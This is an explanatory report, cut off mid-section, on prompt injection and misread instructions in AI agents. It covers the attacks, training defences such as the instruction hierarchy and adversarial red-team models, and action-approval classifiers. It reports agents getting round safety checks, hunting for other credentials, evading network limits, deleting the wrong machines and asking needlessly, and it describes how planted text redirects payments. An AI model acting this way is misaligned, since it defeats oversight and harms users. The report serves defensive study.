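# Misread and injected instructions in AI agents, and the case for runtime limits

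## How an AI agent comes to act on the wrong instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action and reading its result before choosing the next. Companies and private users use agents to answer mail, write and run code, book travel and pay bills. A common cause of mistakes in these tasks is that the agent acts on the wrong instruction. Sometimes an attacker has planted text in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows that text as if its user or operator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. At other times the instruction is genuine, but the agent misunderstands it.

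Researchers and developers disagree about the remedy. Some want to train the model to judge better. Some add an approval classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Others want runtime limits, restrictions that ordinary software enforces while the agent runs, whatever the model decides. Comparing these proposals requires some knowledge of how an agent turns text into action.

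### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot send an email or delete a file. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies that ability. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop sits at the centre of other agents:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, one long text that contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
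2. The model continues the text. It writes either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. If the model wrote a tool call, the harness carries it out with ordinary code and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a reply without a tool call.

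The model therefore never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on its Claude models. It emits a request, and other software determines whether and how to execute it. Every action an agent takes passes through that software.

The prompt grows with each tool call because every new version contains the entire previous prompt plus the latest tool output. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Late in a long task, most of the prompt can come from files, web pages and other people's messages, with the user's request taking up a few lines near the top.

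The harness gives each of these pieces a role to keep them apart. OpenAI's interface ranks the roles in order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's interface puts tool output, marked as a tool result, inside a user message. The model receives the roles as part of the same stream of text, so whether it separates what the user wants from what a stranger wrote depends on its training.

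### Why a model can take data for a command

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless website might look up an account by gluing whatever name a visitor typed onto the end of an SQL command. If the visitor typed a piece of SQL in place of a name, the database would execute it. This is SQL injection. The remedy that OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* puts first, as guidance from a foundation for software security, is the prepared statement. The programmer writes the complete command in advance and leaves a placeholder where the name will go:

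`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program passes in the visitor's text afterwards, as a separate value. The structure of the command is already fixed by then, so the text can only be a name to look up, whatever it contains. The defense therefore works without anyone having to predict what attackers might type.

A language model has no placeholder of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or fragment of a word, and the model predicts a likely continuation from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions that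 the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

Models seem to identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its role label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence from models' internal activity. The researchers placed identical passages of web text under five different role labels and trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the label from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then tested the probe on text that read like a user's message but was labelled as tool output. In three models, the probe put the probability that this text was the user's at 79 to 88 per cent, not far below the figures for text correctly labelled as the user's. Across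 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this role confusion, from 2 per cent where the probe found the least to 70 per cent where it found the most.

David C's description is a little too absolute, because the missing separation between instructions and documents depends partly on the model's design. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same list of numbers whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to those numbers whenever the token belongs to a document, so the two differ from the first layer onwards. Without any training against attacks, the average success rate of injections fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on one set of tests and from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on another. But the model still has to learn how to use this difference, and many attacks succeeded.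 The tests also used small models answering single questions, not agents in a loop.

A database never needs to run a name typed into a web form as a command, but an agent often has to act on what it reads. A user who asks an agent to pay the week's invoices wants it to take the payee, amount and account number from documents that other people sent. Telling the agent to ignore everything in those documents would be safe, but it then couldn't pay the invoices.

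Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker's text reaches the model through a web page, email, file or tool result. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, where an applicant hides text in a CV and the model approves the applicant for interview. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the user is the victim and has no reason to suspect anything. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that controlling a single document or search result can be enough if the agent will read it during its ordinary work.

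### Misread instructions

An agent can get a genuine instruction wrong even without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases and describes several from its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Some errors begin with an ambiguous request. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the request left out a detail, and the agent guessed when it could have asked.

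An agent can also understand the request but be wrong about what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or believe that a branch is its own. Anthropic calls these honest mistakes. Its log also includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database, the live one that customers depend on. Anthropic attributes that attempt to overeagerness. Honest mistakes and overeagerness are hard to tell apart from the outside, because both look like an agent solving its immediate problem.

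An agent can read a restriction too narrowly, as closing off one route while leaving the others open. When a safety check stopped a software release, one agent ran the release again with an option that skips the check. When a system refused its login, another agent began searching configuration files for different credentials. A person might take either refusal to mean "stop and ask". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise mentions rare attempts by the model to get around network restrictions to finish the user's task. An agent can also read a permission too broadly. It might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request does not obviously cover.

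Finally, an instruction can disappear. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once, and a long session may fill it. Bolin explains that Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the accumulated text with a shorter version meant to represent it. If the user said at the start "leave the archive alone" and the shorter version omits it, the model continues without that restriction. Early versions of Codex used a written summary. The current version stores part of the compressed conversation in encrypted form, so a user cannot easily check what was kept.

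### One office assistant, two wrong actions

From here on, this report uses a single invented example. A small firm gives its office manager an AI agent that can read the manager's mail, search the firm's shared files and pay invoices from the firm's bank account. The agent can also move and delete the shared files, because nobody thought to turn off those permissions.

On Monday the manager asks the assistant to pay the invoices that came in last week. The harness puts this request into the prompt, the model writes a tool call to read the mail, and the harness appends the messages and their attachments. One attachment is an invoice from Marsh Print, a real supplier, for a real job. An attacker has tampered with it and planted text that directs the payment to an account of the attacker's own. The model should now write the first of these two tool calls, and it writes the second:

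`pay_invoice(supplier="Marsh Print", account="...4471", amount=1840)`

`pay_invoice(supplier="Marsh Print", account="...9026", amount=1840)`

The harness runs the request because it is correctly formed and calls a tool that the assistant may use. The bank then checks that the credentials are valid and the funds sufficient, and transfers the money.

On Tuesday the manager writes "clear out the old accounts". The manager wants the assistant to move the files of former customers into the archive. But to clear an account can also mean to pay what is owing on it, and to clear something out often means to throw it away. The assistant searches the shared files, finds a folder of the firm's bookkeeping from past years, which the firm has to keep for the tax authorities, and writes:

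`delete_folder(path="Shared/Accounts 2019-2023")`

Again the request is well formed, and the file server confirms that the assistant has the right to delete. No component has broken down on either day. The assistant passed each check because it works with the manager's own authority, and the checks covered only whether it may perform this kind of action, not whether the manager wanted it.

Computer scientists have called cases like the Monday one "confused deputy" problems since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing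 file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The user had no permission to write to that file but could do so through the compiler, which nobody had intended.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had "no way to keep them apart". His solution was to give the program a separate token for each file, called a capability, that identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold its own token for the statistics file, and users would hand over tokens for their own output files. Users would have no token for the billing file, so they could not hand one over.

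Kashyap and colleagues explicitly compare AI agents to Hardy's confused deputy. The attacker has no access to the firm's bank account, so the planted text gets the assistant to use its own access for the attacker. Hardy's solution requires a program that can state, for each action, on whose behalf it acts. A model that draws its next action from a single stream of text cannot reliably do so, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The agent in the Tuesday case serves only one master, so it is not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but it too uses somebody's authority for something they never wanted.

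### What makes an action high-stakes

An action is high-stakes if its harm is large or hard to undo. Payments, deletions and disclosures of private data are the usual examples. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an approval classifier that is meant to stop actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". The more detailed default rules in Anthropic's earlier account also cover actions that make a system harder to monitor, such as switching off its logs, and actions that affect other people's work, such as changing shared resources the agent did not create.

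A tool's name is a poor guide to the stakes. Claude Code may edit files inside the user's project without a check by the classifier, because programmers keep a record of earlier versions and can review the changes. The same edit to a file with no saved earlier version could be permanent. Access to confidential mail is riskier when the agent can also send messages, because it can then disclose what it reads, and a disclosure can't be undone. For prompt injection, David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, the office assistant is a high-stakes system even when the manager asks it only to summarise the mail.

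### How researchers measure success

The basic measure for prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Testers calculate it in different ways, which can give very different results. The rate per attempt divides successful attempts by all attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, where a scenario might be, for example, one user request combined with one attacker's goal. The rate within k attempts is the same measure, but with the attacker given a fixed number of tries, k, in each scenario.

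If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the attacker would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2 per cent chance per attempt becomes 18 per cent over ten attempts and 87 per cent over a hundred. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the rate within k attempts has to be measured because it cannot be reliably computed from the rate per attempt. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 20 scenarios and 20 of the 200 succeed, a rate of 10 per cent per attempt. The rate within ten attempts is also 10 per cent if all the successes are in two scenarios, but it is 100 per cent if one attempt succeeds in each scenario. Results also depend on whether the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them in response to how the agent and its defences behave.

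A low attack success rate means little unless we also know what share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every request is also safe from injection.

The most familiar test that reports both is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built as a set of simulated workplaces with mailboxes, bank accounts and booking systems that the agent's tool calls really change. Each workplace has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gave 629 security cases in the first version:

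| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, much like the Marsh Print invoice. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated workplace to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another language model to score the runs, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the scoring model.

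AgentDojo has three main metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Testers can also run several attacks on each case and report the share of cases in which at least one succeeds.

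A low attack success rate can reflect an agent's incompetence. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can partly check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and seeing whether the agent can achieve it. The success rate also leaves out partial harm. One goal required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and send out the user's personal information, and it scored zero although the agent often did one of the two.

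Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. It now has more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. Newer tests are meant to be closer to real work. *StepGuard* (2026) adds one called AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which some of the instructions from third parties are helpful, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

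AgentDojo is much less informative about misread instructions. An agent that misunderstands a task fails it, and its benign utility score drops by the same amount whether it gave up or deleted the firm's tax records.

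## The first view: train the model to know whose instructions count

The office assistant paid the wrong account and deleted the wrong folder because the model chose badly, and the most direct remedy is to train it to choose better. Researchers at the AI laboratories, who build the models and can change them, hold this view most strongly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra calls alignment, a model's disposition to act as its developers and users intend, "the primary lever" against misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever it uses tools, but treats that as an additional layer.

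### Why its supporters rely on judgement

The main argument is that no fixed rule can sort text into instructions and data, because the same text can be either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is only information in one context, but in another implies a directive to share project details, which the organisation has forbidden. The same problem arises with an honest invoice from Marsh Print that says "pay to account 4471". The agent should report that line as a fact if the manager wants a summary of the week's mail, and act on it if the manager wants the bills paid, so software can't classify the line without seeing the manager's request.

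Attackers use context too. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A filter that inspects incoming text usually misses these attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context. The agent at least has its user's request as context. OpenAI expects that "a maximally intelligent AI model" would resist social engineering better than a human worker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets the goal that users could trust the agent in its web browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

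Supporters also think a model can become safer without becoming less useful. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects a blanket ban on following instructions in less trusted text. A model with good judgement would ignore the attacker's account number and still pay the bill.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the sources of text and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI's current ranking keeps the order of system, developer and user, and puts tool output last.

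Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into an exact rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th source would accept, counting down from the most trusted. At each level:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the rule with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for just the answer. No response can satisfy both, so the model drops the student's request and offers a hint. If the student had asked for help in Spanish, the model could satisfy both instructions and should answer in Spanish.

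The rule is less help with the Marsh Print invoice. The manager asked the assistant to pay last week's invoices, and nothing in that request excludes account 9026. Strictly applied, the rule allows the planted instruction because it doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. The model has to work out for itself that the manager wants the money to reach Marsh Print and that a changed account number is a reason to stop. It needs judgement to recognise a conflict before it can use the ranking to settle it.

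Four levels are also rather few for an office. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of privilege, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more. Mail from the firm's owner, a colleague, a supplier and a stranger all reaches the assistant as tool output, at the lowest rank.

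### How examples teach the ranking

Wallace and colleagues taught the hierarchy by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They used two kinds of example:

- For lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher ones, they took a compound request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces and put the pieces at different levels. The correct answer was the one the model would give to the whole request.
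- For lower-ranked instructions that conflict with the higher ones, they added an attack to an ordinary conversation. The correct answer was usually the one the model would have given had it never seen the attack, or a refusal where there was no way to proceed.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including kinds that the researchers had left out of the training examples. It also refused or ignored some harmless requests. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that every instruction in web pages and other tool output is illegitimate. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that looks up basketball scores, but an agent that pays invoices needs training that makes finer distinctions.

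A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had started slightly earlier with only two levels, prompt and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separated the two with reserved markers and used ordinary software to remove anything in the data that could imitate a marker. The group then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. Handwritten attacks now succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. On Llama, the success rate of attacks composed and refined by another language model fell from 97 to 9 per cent, but the success rate of attacks optimised with the target model's own gradients fell only from 97 to 58 per cent. The training examples contained no such optimised attacks.

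*SecAlign* (2024) improved on this by showing the model a wrong answer next to the right one. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version for agents, builds each training example as follows:

1. Take a request with its document, and pick a second request with its own document at random.
2. Insert the second pair into the first document as an injection, at a random position.
3. Have the original model answer each request separately, without the injection. The answer to the first is the preferred response, w, and the answer to the second is the rejected response, l.
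4. Train the model to prefer w to l when it sees the injected document, x.

The last step uses a standard method, direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity:

`−log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ] )`

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model makes w more likely, and l less likely, than the original did. The random positions and the model's own answers are used to keep everything else about the model unchanged, and nobody has to label examples by hand. The original SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8 per cent, with no loss of usefulness.

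### Training against an attacker that adapts

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for training as the model learns to resist them. In adversarial training, an attacking model generates new attacks that target the defending model's current weaknesses. Both OpenAI and Anthropic combine this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

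Choosing the reward is difficult because the defender may learn to fool a second model that grades it, or to refuse everything if only resistance is rewarded. Guo and colleagues therefore used very simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, where a few lines of Python can check the result. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current defender, and revises it based on the score until it runs out of attempts. The final message becomes a training example. One family of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left that family out, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

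They trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, in this way:

| Test (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of chats preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
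| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The claim that resistance doesn't make a model worse at other things is nearly right here. The model remained as good at science, but its chat became slightly worse. The training also helped against human attackers. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with a bounty for success, and let them refine their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks before the model was trained and 11.7 per cent afterwards, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

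### GPT-Red

The attacking model's weights stayed fixed in that experiment, so it never learned anything. Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained together. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

GPT-Red practises in simulated settings. Each setting specifies which text the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the defender responds and tries again. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders are a varied collection of models, which earn rewards for both resisting the attack and completing the original task, so a defender can't earn a reward by refusing the task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red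 has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI uses these defenders as practice partners and doesn't sell them. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, its next commercial model. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had generated injections for each model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it is dangerous. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. It also attacked an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

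In an earlier example from December 2025, OpenAI built an attacker to target its own browser agent. The attacker could test a candidate attack in a simulator and then read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against this new class of attacks and released the improved version to all users.

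The main result for GPT-Red is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation, fails one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of *direct* injection as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no rise in needless refusals.

But the Marsh Print attack is indirect. OpenAI added figures for indirect attacks in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that Sol failed on 3.77 per cent of them, about 75 times the direct rate. OpenAI continued the same training for its next model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model resists 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, roughly eighteenfold, in two months.

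Those are large gains, measured in settings that OpenAI had kept out of the training. But the attacks came from the same line of attackers that the models had trained against, and a model may resist those better than new ones. Tests by outsiders, which a later section compares, are the better guide to how well the models resist new attackers.

### Training against misreading

Training a model to resist attackers doesn't by itself teach it to understand its own user. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most robust model against injection at release. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, as a coding agent, it went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes this to overeagerness and to the model reading instructions permissively, assuming it may do anything not "explicitly and unambiguously" prohibited. In one case, a user authorised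 the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on a server). The model couldn't find them where it looked, chose three others without asking, and ran a destructive clean-up on those. It later acknowledged that work on one of them might be lost.

One response is to train the model to stop and get the user's approval before certain kinds of action. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy that lists them. The policy is in the system or developer message, so developers can change it without retraining the model, and the instruction hierarchy gives it priority over anything in a web page or an email. In tests of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that needed approval. If the model applies the policy, a rule to ask before any payment to a new account would catch the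 Monday payment, and a rule to ask before deleting shared folders would catch Tuesday's deletion.

Agents can also ask too often. OpenAI has a test environment for agents that ask permission when the task is clear and no policy requires it, which OpenAI treats as a way of avoiding work. Training therefore has to teach the model to recognize when a request is unclear. An agent should ask before acting on "Clear out the old accounts" but not before acting on "Move the folder Smith 2019 into the archive."

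The other response is to train the model to respect limits, including unstated ones. OpenAI added warnings to earlier models' prompts to stop them from overwriting other people's changes to a file. For GPT-5.6, it replaced those warnings with training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both models scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires a correct result. The training roughly made up for the missing warnings but left plenty of room for improvement.

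GPT-6 Astra did much better. Its training included many worked examples of applying OpenAI's written principles, including what common sense requires of an agent. The training also penalised unauthorised actions during other tasks. OpenAI then tested how it behaves when it meets a barrier, such as being denied access. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI built this test only after Astra's training was complete, so the training can't have included it.

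A second set of tests put the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, much like the Tuesday case. Without a confirmation policy, Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8 per cent of runs and Astra in 3.4 per cent. Adding the policy lowered Sol's rate to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's only to 3.0 per cent. Astra seems to have already learned most of what the policy contains. OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so these figures can't show how much any single method contributed.

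### The lack of a guarantee

Critics of this view accept that training makes failures rarer, but object that it gives no guarantee for inputs nobody has tried yet, and the attacker chooses the next input. In an early example, StruQ's defence was weakest against a kind of attack missing from its training. More recently, Guo and colleagues froze their improved model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, with a reward for each violation. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed during training. A model in use at a firm is also fixed until its supplier updates it, while attackers can keep adapting.

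OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, and expects that the problem, like online scams, will never be fully "solved". Anthropic rewards Claude during training for refusing injected instructions in simulated web pages, but says that even a 1 per cent attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

They answer that every defence in use is imperfect, and that companies already employ people whom a clever fraudster can deceive. They care about how often attacks work and how many resources the attacker needs, and both are improving. The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the gain. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at a failure rate of 3.77 per cent, and a 19 per cent chance at Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent. Most criminals are also weaker attackers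 than GPT-Red, which can practise on OpenAI's models at enormous scale.

The answer is valid but limited. A thousand tries would bring the probability back up to 88 per cent, and sending a thousand emails costs little. An attack that works on one firm's assistant may also work on every other assistant that uses the same model, whereas a fraudster usually has to deceive human clerks one at a time. Some defences do give a narrow guarantee. For example, a bank that caps transfers at £500 will refuse to send £1,840 whatever the model has read.

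OpenAI's own advice allows for such caps. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker but expects customers to mislead them sometimes, so it also uses software to limit how much they can refund. In the same article, OpenAI adds that a model intelligent enough to resist manipulation will not always be feasible or affordable for a given application.

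## The second view: have another judge check each action

Even a well-trained agent sometimes chooses the wrong tool call, but the call has no effect until the harness carries it out. Supporters of the second view have another judge, either a person or a second model, check the call before then and allow or block it. Claude Code now uses a model as the judge by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex.

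### Why a second judge could catch what the agent missed

An agent is a poor judge of its own actions, partly because of how it is trained. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether each action should run, and developers can test and revise its approval policy independently of the agent.

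A judge can also read different text than the agent does. On Monday, the office assistant read the tampered invoice before proposing to pay account 9026. A judge that reads only the manager's request and the proposed payment never sees the attacker's text, so it can't obey it.

The judge does not need to be a better model than the agent. *SEAM* (2026) ran agents that operate a computer through its screen on about 450 harmful tasks. It also showed the same model the same view and asked whether to stop or proceed. Across five set-ups, the model as reviewer answered "stop" for 53 to 88 per cent of the harmful actions that it carried out as an agent. A reviewer that always answered "stop" would score 100 per cent, so evaluating a judge requires both its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it allows) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks).

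### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code puts checks at three points:

1. A probe scans each tool result, such as a web page or the output of a command, before the agent reads it. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the system adds a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.
2. When the agent proposes an action, an approval classifier allows or blocks it.
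3. If the classifier keeps blocking, the system stops the agent and turns to the user.

The probe only warns the agent, which still sees the suspicious text. Anthropic gives no separate error rate for the probe. The classifier can stop an action, but many actions never reach it. Claude Code lets the agent read files, search them and make edits inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. Some users have standing rules that allow certain actions, such as running any Python script. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

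The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that it can't sway the classifier toward approving an action, and removes tool outputs because injected text arrives through them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when the commentary and outputs were left in. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. More recent versions also give the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether an upload's destination is public.

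Under its instructions, the classifier treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but companies can add their own servers and services. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier also checks the handover, because the second agent would otherwise mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's.

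To keep costs down, the classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives a tool result with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

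### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, which enforces limits on which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The reviewer examines only requests to cross those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

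According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a Codex agent. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and the tool outputs, which Anthropic's classifier doesn't see. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. It has more context than the classifier, but injected text can reach it.

After a denial, the agent is told to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can deny it again.

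### The error rates that the developers published

| Judge | Error | Test data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | False alarms | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Misses | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | Misses | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Denials of actions that users had approved | Sample of real traffic at OpenAI | 0.9% |
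| Auto-review | Misses | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Misses | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most informative here because it comes from real mistakes, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic accepted some of those misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions, but it wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary traffic.

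OpenAI's 9.7 per cent doesn't show that its reviewer is better, since OpenAI wrote the test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. The 0.7 per cent for injections covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rises to 9.8 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those actions because they weren't serious enough to block.

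Both developers have kept working on their judges. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to write synthetic attacks on auto mode, and used the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but, like some agents, read the user's permission too broadly.

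### Requests that leave the limits unstated

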